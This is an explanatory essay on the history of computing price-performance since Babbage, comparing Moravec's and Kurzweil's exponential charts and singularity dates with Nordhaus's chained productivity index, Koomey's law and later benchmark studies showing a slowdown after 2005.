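# Exponential trends in computing since Babbage's time, and the singularity predictions built on them

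## How a line on a chart became a prediction of the singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast or too deep for people now to foresee its results. The best-known predicted dates for it are based on the history of computing. The price of a calculation has fallen enormously since the nineteenth century, when Charles Babbage designed mechanical calculating engines. From the 1970s on, a few writers, chiefly the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, plotted that fall on charts and extended the line to predict when machines would match and then surpass people.

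### Exponential growth and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Suppose $1,000 buys a machine that does 1,000 calculations per second, and the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every two years. Two years is then its doubling time. The same money buys 2,000 calculations per second after two years and 4,000 after four. After twenty years the speed has doubled ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024, to about a million calculations per second. If it had instead grown by 1,000 calculations per second every two years, it would have reached 11,000. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years.

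This kind of growth is hard to read on ordinary graph paper. If the sheet is just tall enough for the value in year 40, the value in year 30 is about 3 percent of the way up, and everything before that looks like zero. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical steps stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 1,000 to 10,000 is the same as the distance from 1 million to 10 million. Each doubling then raises the point by the same amount, and since the doublings come at equal intervals, the points fall on a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

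| Years from the start | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Height on the logarithmic chart (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.02 million | 6.0 |
| 30 | 32.8 million | 7.5 |
| 40 | 1.05 billion | 9.0 |

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. Ten doublings make roughly a thousandfold increase, so that is a doubling time of two years.

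The lines on the historical charts curve slightly upward. Moravec's (1998) chart, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, shows how much computing $1,000 bought between 1900 and 1997. Its caption gives a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, so the average doubling time fell from four years to two. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) found a similar curve in his chart of 49 machines and interpreted it as double exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

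Even double exponential growth has a finite value at every date. A curve with a finite-time singularity, by contrast, becomes infinite at a definite date. For example, 1/(2045 − t), where t is the calendar year, equals 0.1 in 2035 and 1 in 2044, and grows without limit as 2045 approaches. Kurzweil says explicitly that his singularity is not of this kind. He writes that growth rates stay finite and that the curve only looks vertical to people with present human abilities.

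Moore's law is narrower than any of these charts because it describes only the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys, also depends on how fast the chip runs, how engineers arrange the parts and what the finished machine costs.

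### From a remark to a date

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This is Ulam's one-sentence summary, though later writers have often treated it as a quotation from von Neumann. Ulam gives no chart or mechanism and does not date the conversation. Nothing in the summary concerns hardware or machine intelligence. In the sentence just before it, von Neumann worries that humanity might lose its interest in science.

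The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument for the explosion does not use a curve of hardware costs or give a rate of growth.

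Moravec brought in the hardware trend. He was a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, where his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already adequate for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's work on computer vision convinced him of the opposite. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts that in 1974 he compiled a chart of the price of a transistor: $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960, and one cent in 1970. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) estimated that the computers of the day were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing and hearing, and argued that electronics could close the gap in ten years. The essay also describes a milder feedback loop than Good's: more computing power would improve programmers' tools, and better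 tools would speed up the work.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec charted the cost of computing. He thought that a humanlike computer needed ten trillion operations per second. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. His next book, *Robot*, raised the requirement tenfold but still gave a date of about 2030 for a personal computer. Moravec explains that data from the 1990s showed costs falling faster than before. These dates are for hardware; Moravec addressed software separately in 1991. He expected it to come from robotics, by adding abilities to machines in roughly the order in which animals evolved them. On that schedule, robots would reason like people sometime in the 2030s.

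Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined Good's intelligence explosion with Moravec's curve. He had already used the word "singularity" in a magazine column in 1983 and in a novel in 1986. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve", and he cited *Mind Children* for that curve. "Based largely on this trend", he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

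Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind. He also described how the prediction might fail. If brains were far more powerful than most of his colleagues supposed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

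Kurzweil generalized the trend into the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially or faster because each generation helps to build the next. He set it out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), restated it in the 2001 essay, and based *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) on it. He applies the law to biological evolution as well as to machines and treats the falling cost of computing as one example among many, though the computing chart is his most quantitative evidence. He calculates that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

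Kurzweil argues that people miss exponential growth because they extend the recent past in a straight line. He illustrates this with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. The full board would take about 18 million trillion. By Kurzweil's count, computers went through slightly more than 32 doublings between the Second World War and 2001, which put them at the start of the second half of the board.

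Kurzweil and Vinge use the word "singularity" slightly differently. For Vinge, it is a point at which existing models of the world stop working. Kurzweil defines it as change so rapid and profound that it ruptures "the fabric of human history", but he believes people can still say meaningful things about life afterward, and his curve continues through it without a break. Recent usage is closer to Kurzweil's. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and described it as one exponential curve with no single tipping point.

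### The argument in six steps

Moravec and Kurzweil use different data and predict different dates, but their arguments follow the same steps, and Vinge borrows the middle ones.

1. Computing power per dollar can be measured across technologies. An adding machine, a vacuum-tube computer and a microprocessor all calculate, and all have a price, so one scale can hold them. Moravec used millions of instructions per second (MIPS) for $1,000. Kurzweil prefers speed per unit cost to a count of transistors because it also captures improvements in the way engineers design whole computers.

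2. This quantity has grown exponentially, or faster, for a century or more. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes a rapid and persistent fall in the expense of computation that began with mechanical calculators, long before the first chip.

3. A new technology takes over whenever an old one stalls. Kurzweil counts five computing paradigms: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Each delivers exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then the next one carries the growth on. Kurzweil could therefore predict that Moore's law would die by 2019 and, in the same passage, that the growth of computing would survive it.

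4. The trend will therefore continue. Kurzweil's reason is feedback: better computers help to design their successors, and success attracts more money. Moravec points to the record of the industry. In the mid-1970s experienced engineers listed the physical obstacles that would soon stop the chip, and progress then sped up, because fixes for those obstacles had been waiting in research laboratories until someone had a reason to pay for them.

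5. The trend will pass the computing power of a brain at a predictable date. This takes an estimate of what the brain does, and the rest is arithmetic: divide the brain's figure by the present machine's, count the doublings in the result and multiply by the doubling time. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the brain at perhaps 100 million MIPS and a personal computer of 1997 at a little over 100. The ratio is about a million, or twenty doublings. At one year per doubling the lines cross in about 2017, at eighteen months in 2027, and at two years in 2037. Moravec's own answer was the 2020s.

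6. Intelligence, and then runaway progress, will follow. The first half of this step needs a link between hardware and ability, and Moravec supplies one with his claim that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. The second half is Good's explosion, or something like it. Kurzweil asks the reader to picture a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year of their work would be like a millennium, and they would spend some of it on making themselves more intelligent still.

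Kurzweil's two famous dates belong to the sixth step. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the singularity, which he defines as a rupture in human history, by 2045. He reaffirmed both dates in 2024. The 2029 prediction is about what machines will be able to do, so a computer that only matched the brain's raw speed would not fulfil it.

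## Measuring clerks, adding machines and microprocessors on one scale

The first of those six steps needs a common scale for very different machines. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built one in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He documented and rated 253 devices, from a clerk with pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated what a calculation cost on each. He found growth as large as Moravec and Kurzweil describe, but almost all of it came after about 1944.

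### The clerk as the unit

Nordhaus's unit of computing power is the speed of manual calculation, roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. He calls the unit a "computation per second", which is confusing because a clerk at that speed needs 7 seconds for a single addition. The unit also differs from Kurzweil's calculations per second. A computer that executes one million instructions per second rates about 150 million on Nordhaus's scale.

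The baseline almost had to be a person, because hardly anyone in the nineteenth century owned a calculating machine. Babbage never completed his engines, so they have no selling price or measured speed. The first calculator to sell in any number was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820. It was as big as an upright piano. Nordhaus tried to use a variant of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. By his count, manufacturers had made about 690 calculating machines of all kinds by 1880, and 910,000 by 1920.

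He based his estimate of a clerk's speed partly on a comparison that the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published in 1909. A clerk earning eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand. With a Burroughs machine, the same clerk took a minute and a half, a sixth of the time. Burroughs sold these machines, so its comparison may overstate their advantage.

In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan faced an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. They added 50 numbers of three to six digits each, and the champion averaged 75 seconds against the calculator's 120. Multiplication and division ended in a standoff, and the abacus won four of the five contests. Nordhaus infers that a champion's abacus was about four and a half times as fast as manual calculation. By the same estimate, the electric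 calculator was a little under three times as fast as manual calculation, half the speedup Burroughs had claimed for its own machine almost forty years earlier.

Few abacus users were champions, though. Nordhaus also found that the lowest grade of the Japanese licensing examinations for abacus users in the 1950s required a speed only about 10 percent above manual calculation. The same abacus therefore rates 1.1 or 4.5 depending on the user. Every hand-operated device has this problem, which disappears only when machines run without a person entering each number.

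### Linking one measure to the next

Ideally, an economist would list the tasks people use calculation for, find the price of each task in every year, and weight those prices by the tasks' importance. Nobody recorded the data for this, so Nordhaus uses a chain of measures, each suited to the machines of its time.

| Measure | Period in which he uses it | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition time | Up to about 1944 | Time to add two numbers of a standard length |
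| Moravec's formula | Mainly from 1940, with estimates for earlier devices | Addition and multiplication times, memory, word length |
| Knight's formula | 1944–1972 | Calculation time, input and output time, memory, word length |
| Millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | 1944 to the 1980s | Rate at which the machine executes instructions |
| Benchmark programs such as Dhrystone and SPEC | From 1984 | Time to complete a fixed set of programs |

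Moravec's formula is the link between hand calculation and electronics. It measures how much information a machine delivers per second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The word length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the machine handles, and a decimal digit takes 3.32 bits. The formula divides the information in one operation by the average time of an operation in seconds, assuming the machine does seven additions for every multiplication.

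A clerk working with five-digit numbers has a word length of 16.6 bits. Nordhaus assigns manual calculation a memory of one digit, or 3.32 bits. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 and the denominator is (7 × 7 + 80)/8 = 16.1, so the clerk rates almost exactly 1.

The same formula can be applied to ENIAC, the electronic computer funded by the US Army that went into service in 1946. An earlier draft of the study, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), lists its parameters: words of ten decimal digits (33.2 bits), a memory of 82.5 bytes (660 bits), 5,000 additions per second and 385 multiplications per second. One operation carries 6 + 9.4 + 16.6 = 32 bits. An addition takes 0.0002 seconds and a multiplication 0.0026, so the average is (7 × 0.0002 + 0.0026)/8 = 0.0005 seconds. Dividing 32 by 0.0005 gives 64,000, so ENIAC did the arithmetic of 64,000 clerks. Nearly all of the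 gain came from speed, since the information per operation only doubled while the average operation became about 32,000 times faster.

The draft itself rates ENIAC at about 40,000 clerks, because it uses a slightly different version of the formula and averages the result with a measure by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight wanted to capture more than arithmetic. In 1966 he published an index that Nordhaus summarizes as

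power ≈ 10⁶ × √[(word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)]

Knight took his mix of operations from real work: 100 scientific problems on two IBM computers and nine commercial programs, such as accounting and inventory control, on a third. His underlying data seem to be lost, so they are hard to check against other studies. His index also gives memory far more weight than Moravec's does. Doubling ENIAC's memory would raise its rating by 3 percent under Moravec's formula and by 41 percent under Knight's.

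A computer's MIPS rating is its clock speed, in millions of cycles per second, divided by the number of cycles an instruction takes. The measure is easy to compute but rather crude, because it counts every instruction equally, even though an instruction on a long number does more than one on a short number, and a division does more than an addition. Nordhaus likens it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer, is rated at exactly 1 MIPS, and later ratings are relative to it.

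The last link is a family of test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC. The 2000 version times a computer as it plays chess, compiles programs, recognizes faces, simulates a car crash and calculates the behaviour of quarks, among other tasks. These tasks have little in common with adding up a column of ledger entries, but they are connected by a series of machines, each rated on two neighbouring measures. If a computer scores 10 on the old measure and 200 on the new one, every later score on the new measure can be divided by 20 to convert it to the old one. In practice the ratio varies from machine to machine. To convert Knight's index, Nordhaus multiplies it in the draft by 22.74, an average ratio that excludes outliers.

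Small errors at each link in a chain like this could add up to a large one. Nordhaus tested for this by going back to plain arithmetic. His colleague Ray Fair had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. Nordhaus reports that, based on these times, the Dell equals 470 billion clerks by Moravec's formula and 410 billion by the chained index. With the word length and memory that the draft lists for a Dell of that speed, the formula as printed gives only about 150 billion. A factor of three is still small on a scale that runs to hundreds of billions. The test covers only addition and multiplication, so it doesn't show whether the chain is accurate for chess or crash simulation.

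### From the price of a machine to the cost of a calculation

The cost per calculation depends on a machine's purchase price, how long it lasts and the labor needed to run it. Nordhaus counts 10 percent of the price per year as interest and another 10 percent as depreciation, and he assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. ENIAC cost about $487,000, which works out to $97,000 a year, or $49 an hour. It did the arithmetic of 64,000 clerks, so its capital cost was less than a tenth of a cent for each hour of clerk's work it replaced, in 1946 dollars.

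He then adds operating costs, mainly the wages of the people who run the machine. In the draft's figures, capital makes up 96 percent of the cost of a calculation on ENIAC, but operating costs make up most of it on a hand-operated calculator. For a Burroughs Model 9 of 1905, capital is only 18 percent. The machine cost $359, or less than four cents an hour, and its operator earned several times as much. This partly explains the slow progress before the war. While a person had to enter each number, even a free machine would have left most of the cost in place.

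Finally, Nordhaus adjusts for inflation in two ways. One series divides the cost of computing by the general price level. The other divides it by wages, which gives the hours of work needed to pay for a given amount of computing. For example, a million seconds of manual calculation is 278 hours of work, which cost $458 in 2006 dollars at nineteenth-century wages.

### How good the data are

Reliable data on early machines is scarce. Nordhaus and Eric Weese, who helped him with the historical research, found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Published speed estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three. Many of the machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumes that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. He thinks all his estimates for years before 1945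 are subject to large errors.

The prices are no more reliable, as Nordhaus acknowledges in the notes to his 2002 draft. For the Z1, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in the 1930s, he uses the cost of rebuilding the machine half a century later, because nobody knows the original price. One historian puts the price of the Harvard Mark I of 1944 at $200,000, and another puts it at $500,000. The true cost of EDSAC, completed at Cambridge in 1949, lies somewhere between £2,500 and $1 million, and Nordhaus uses $100,000, relying on Moravec.

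Nordhaus started from Moravec's list of machines, found it poorly documented and partly inaccurate, and set about checking it. Many machines in Nordhaus's draft still use Moravec's own rating. The source notes for Kurzweil's chart *Exponential Growth of Computing* also cite Moravec's list, so the three writers' charts are not independent measurements.

The draft's figures also need careful handling. The research group AI Impacts republished them in *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018), warning that they appeared to be orders of magnitude away from other sources and that it had not had time to investigate why. The units may explain the discrepancy. The draft lists a 2002 Dell that cost $1,110 and ran at 2,760 MIPS, or 40 cents per MIPS. The draft's cost column lists the same machine at about $0.00000003, because the column gives the cost of one second's use. Anyone who read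 that as the purchase price per MIPS would be wrong by a factor of about 13 million.

The record is much fuller after 1945. The Army surveyed American computers in detail between 1945 and 1961, Knight covered the years to 1966, and the computer scientist John McCallum compiled prices and speeds up to 2003. A threefold error in the figure for an old adding machine could noticeably change the prewar slope, but it is far too small to create or hide a trillionfold gain.

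### Two trillion times the power

Between 1850 and 2006, computing power per machine rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion when adjusted for inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion when measured in hours of work.

These numbers differ for two reasons. An hour's use of a computer in 2006 cost a bit less than a third of what an hour of a clerk's work had cost in 1850, so the cost per computation fell by a factor about 3.5 times as large as the increase in power. Wages also grew about tenfold relative to prices, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

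The growth was very uneven. Nordhaus fitted a line to the cost data and allowed its slope to change every ten years from 1945. The table converts the logarithmic rates he reports to ordinary percentages, because the two differ considerably when growth is fast.

| Period | Yearly increase in calculations per dollar | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than 100 years |
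| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The first rate is so small, and the early data so scattered, that the true rate could be zero. A second method, which compares the typical machine of each period with that of the next, gives gains of around 3 percent a year from manual calculation to the 1940s, roughly the rate of progress in the economy as a whole.

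The published figures for typical machines contain a misprint. They put the cost of a million units of computing at $25.70 in the 1940s, $76.40 in the 1950s and 3.4 cents in the 1960s. The 1950s figure would mean that the price tripled when electronic computers went on sale. But the study's own growth rates show the cost falling steeply in both steps, and they fit only if the figure is $0.764. The individual machines in the draft support this correction, with a median of about 50 cents for the 1950s. The same check shows that the table's labour cost of computing for the 1980s is ten times too high.

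### The break around 1944

Nordhaus also estimated when the trend changed, using a standard statistical test that compares one line through all the data with two separate lines. The best-fitting year was 1944, though the fit is not clearly better than for the years on either side. The result did not depend on the final sample, since the first version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), had already found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the war and rapid growth from 1940 on.

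The break is visible in individual machines. The draft's oldest device, a difference engine of 1857 that the Scheutz family in Sweden built after reading about Babbage's, could do the work of about seven clerks, as could the Burroughs of 1905. Zuse's Z3, a relay machine of 1941, could do the work of about 70, and ENIAC, five years later, the work of 40,000. Speed jumped before cost fell sharply. The typical machine of the 1940s was over 90 times as fast as that of 1900–1939, but a calculation was less than four times cheaper because the first electronic computers were so expensive.

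The pattern is hard to reconcile with a single curve from Babbage's day to the present. If the cost of calculation had halved every 3.6 years, its average rate for 1850–2006, calculation would have been nearly 30 million times cheaper by 1940 than in 1850. Nordhaus estimates that it was five times cheaper on the typical machine of 1900–1939.

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil claims a constant rate of growth, and the flat stretch in the nineteenth century is consistent with double exponential growth, which starts slowly. But double exponential growth should then speed up gradually, whereas Nordhaus's rates rise in two jumps. The first came at the end of the war, after which the rates fell for forty years to less than half their initial postwar level. The second came in the mid-1980s, and the rates then eased a little. They were still higher than the early postwar ones, so there is some acceleration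 over the whole period. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s and left it as an open question.

Nordhaus's prewar result also conflicts with Moravec's chart, on which $1,000 bought a thousand times as much computing in 1940 as in 1900. Two machines in Nordhaus's draft may explain the conflict. For a 1929 Burroughs, he kept Moravec's figures, a price of $15,000 and twice the speed of a clerk. He researched the 1905 Burroughs himself and found that it cost $359 and worked at nearly seven times the speed of a clerk. A trend line that starts from machines like the first climbs steeply to the computers of the 1940s, while one that starts from machines like the second is almost flat until the war. Nordhaus's figures seem more reliable to me here because he went back to manufacturers' documents and handbooks of the period, but neither set is good enough to establish the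 slope by itself.

The break barely weakens a forecast that starts from 1945. The cost of computing halved every year and a half, on average, for sixty years, which is a strong record, and the decline began two decades before Moore made his observation about chips. But the forecast loses the support of the preceding century, and that support was much of the case that the trend does not depend on any one technology. According to Nordhaus's evidence, mechanical calculators improved about as fast as everything else did, and the exceptional growth began when electronics and stored programs arrived.

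### What the chained index leaves out

Benchmarks for modern computers give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared two popular tests of office computers on the same 30 machines over eleven months. The tests ranked the machines' speeds largely the same way, but one showed performance per dollar improving by 46 percent a year and the other by 27 percent. He asked the publishers why and got no explanation. From 1992 to 2002, one of these tests showed improvement of 68 percent a year, against 86 percent for his own index. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 180-fold and 490-fold.

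None of the tests weights its tasks by their importance to users. A quark physics program counts as much as any other in SPEC's scientific set, although few households need it. But no benchmark can account for tasks that older machines could not do at all. A clerk with a pencil cannot run a face-recognition program at any realistic price, so an index based on today's tasks would have fallen even faster than Nordhaus's. He concludes that his figures, if anything, understate the decline in cost. In the draft he was less sure that this held after 1990, because the newer benchmarks diverged so much.

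Official statistics show a much smaller improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the US government's price index for personal computers fell by 29 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computing fell by 58 percent a year between 1990 and 2002. Over ten years, computers become 17 times cheaper at the first rate and over 300 times cheaper at the second. The government's statisticians estimate what a computer's components and features are worth, whereas Nordhaus measures how fast it completes a task. The government index also covers the whole computer, including parts that do no computing. In late 2005 an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price paid for the disk drive, ports, software, case and assembly, which probably did not get cheaper as quickly.

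Nordhaus's measure is the more relevant one for comparisons with the brain's raw speed, which concern operations per second. It is a poor measure of usefulness because it omits reliability, size, network connections, and both the cost and the benefit of software. Nordhaus also warns against treating a trillionfold gain in computing as a comparable gain in welfare. As calculation became cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable purposes, so the value of an additional calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost. The effect on the economy also depended on how much computing equipment there was. Computers, software and office machines made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, after more than half a century of the fastest productivity growth on record.

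## Other measures of progress, and the years since 2006

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, and every figure in it depends on his chain of performance ratings. Other researchers have measured electricity use, storage, cables and newer kinds of chip. They also find exponential or faster growth over many decades, but their doubling times vary more widely. For ordinary processors, growth slowed sharply after about 2005.

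### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Progress can also be measured by electricity use, which requires no price data. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, divided the number of computations a machine can do in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. From ENIAC to the computers of 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now called Koomey's law. That makes 40 doublings in 63 years, or roughly a trillionfold gain.

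The study included only machines whose power use someone had measured, because guesses at power would have added more error than estimates of speed. For speed it used Nordhaus's ratings and scaled 36 further machines to match them, so Koomey's law is not an independent check on how fast computers became. It does show that power use hardly rose with speed. From 1981 to 2009 the performance of a personal computer doubled every 1.45 years, and its computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.49 years. On those trend lines, the machine became about 650,000 times as fast while its power use at full load rose by less than half.

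The rate of improvement varied around the long-run average. Between 1946 and 1958, when computers used vacuum tubes, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Heat made tubes unreliable, which gave designers a reason to save power. Progress was even faster while transistors replaced tubes, then slowed in the era of discrete transistors. Between 1959 and 1961, the most efficient computers did about a hundred times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient ones. From then on, progress came mainly from shrinking transistors, since smaller ones cost less, switch faster and use less power.

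Growth in computing efficiency had already slowed by 2009, when Koomey and colleagues expected the trend to last at least another five to ten years. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found a doubling time of about 2.6 years after 2000. The earlier study may have missed the change because it fitted one line to a 63-year record, and the last nine years had little effect on that line. Koomey called the difference substantial, since efficiency grows a hundredfold in a decade if it doubles every year and a half, but only sixteenfold if it doubles every two and a half years. The slowdown fits the end of Dennard scaling around 2005, after which shrinking a transistor no longer saved as much power.

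Some products have done much better than the average. The chipmaker AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling time of 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and agreed that AMD had beaten its target. Koomey's law describes only computers at full load, and servers in typical businesses come close to full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Engineers can therefore save a lot of electricity by making idle machines use less, but the trend doesn't include those savings.

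In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers that switch with electrons could become 100 billion times as efficient. By 2009 their efficiency had grown by a factor of 40,000. That left a factor of 2.5 million, or about 21 doublings, which would take 33 years at the original rate and 55 years at the revised one.

### Storing, moving and transforming information

Koh and Magee's two papers titled *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2006 and 2008) track what technologies do for their users, regardless of how the technologies work. The 2006 paper covers three tasks: storing information, moving it and transforming it by calculation. Each task has a measure of performance (bits stored in a given volume, the bandwidth of a cable, calculations per second) and a matching measure of cost. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks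 to optical disks, the transport series from single cables to optical ones, and the calculation series from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

The six measures improved by 19 to 37 percent a year, doubling roughly every two to four years. These rates are lower than Nordhaus's for the years after the war, at least partly because five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. A single line through each series averages slow early decades with faster later ones.

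In 2008 Koh and Magee applied the same method to energy. Technology for storing, moving and transforming energy improved by only 3 to 13 percent a year, so doubling times ranged from more than five years to about 23. They attribute the slower progress than in information technology to differences in modularity. Engineers can improve one part of an information system without redesigning the rest, but energy losses tie the parts of an energy system together, so engineers have to develop them at the same time.

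AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) points out that most of the data in the calculation series come from Moravec's list of machines, which makes the series a weak check on Nordhaus. The storage and cable series do not depend on anyone's rating of computers, so they are better evidence that fast exponential growth is real and not a product of that list.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the six trends are exponential at all. They kept only the data points that set a record, and fitted each series with a curve that can bend:

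y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance at time t, and α and β set the level and the slope. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69|λ| years every year. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of seven years would shrink to zero in about a century, and at that date the formula has a finite-time singularity.

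All six series gave a negative λ, and Nagy and colleagues could reject a constant doubling time for each. They don't take the implied singularities literally, since performance cannot become infinite. The margins of error on the dates were also too wide to be useful. They also fitted a pair of exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential. Under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, the joined exponentials scored best on five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the curve with a singularity on four. But the differences were too small to establish which curve fits best.

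Growth accelerated, but the records that Koh and Magee collected fit a smooth acceleration about as well as a sudden break like the one Nordhaus dated to 1944. The possible curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterward, so a good fit to past data gives little reason to trust any one curve's predictions.

### Ordinary processors since 2000

AI Impacts compared several long series of price-performance and found that since the 1940s, the number of instructions per second a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years, or doubled every 1.5 to 1.7 years. The slowest of these estimates comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who used John McCallum's data instead of Moravec's. When they counted floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts), the doubling time rose to 2.3 years. AI Impacts found that the price-performance of the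 cheapest hardware improved much more slowly between 2011 and 2017, growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five.

The most careful extension of Nordhaus's work is *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, by the Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023). It chains together results from three generations of the SPEC benchmarks, as Nordhaus had chained his measures, and matches each processor to its price. Each processor has up to four scores, because SPEC tests whole-number and floating-point arithmetic separately, and for each measures both how quickly a computer finishes one task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time. A chip with several cores (separate processing units) can finish more tasks in a given time without finishing any single task sooner.

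Their tables give yearly declines on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the "9 percent" they report for 2005 to 2015 means that computing per dollar grew 23 percent a year. The results are as follows, converted to doubling times.

| SPEC score | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Whole numbers, one task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
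| Floating point, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Floating point, one task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Cost rose |
| Average of the four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

The 21-year average doubling time calls for caution because it depends heavily on the score for single floating-point tasks, where the cost of computing rose by about 15 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users pushed up the price of suitable machines, and that the pandemic chip shortages may have raised it further. Without the floating-point score, the average doubling time for 2015 to 2022 is 7.7 years. The benchmarks also come mostly from high-end servers, and volunteers uploaded some of the prices to hobbyist websites.

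Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s in their abstract and say that there was none earlier. But in their figures for ordinary processors, the yearly rate of decline fell by more than half in 2005 and fell again in 2015. These slowdowns are at odds with the shrinking doubling times that Nagy and colleagues had extrapolated from the earlier records.

Growth in price-performance has slowed far less for graphics processing units (GPUs), a newer kind of chip, than for ordinary processors. A GPU does many calculations at the same time. Engineers designed it for video, and AI developers have used it for machine learning since about 2010. GPU price-performance doubled every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022.

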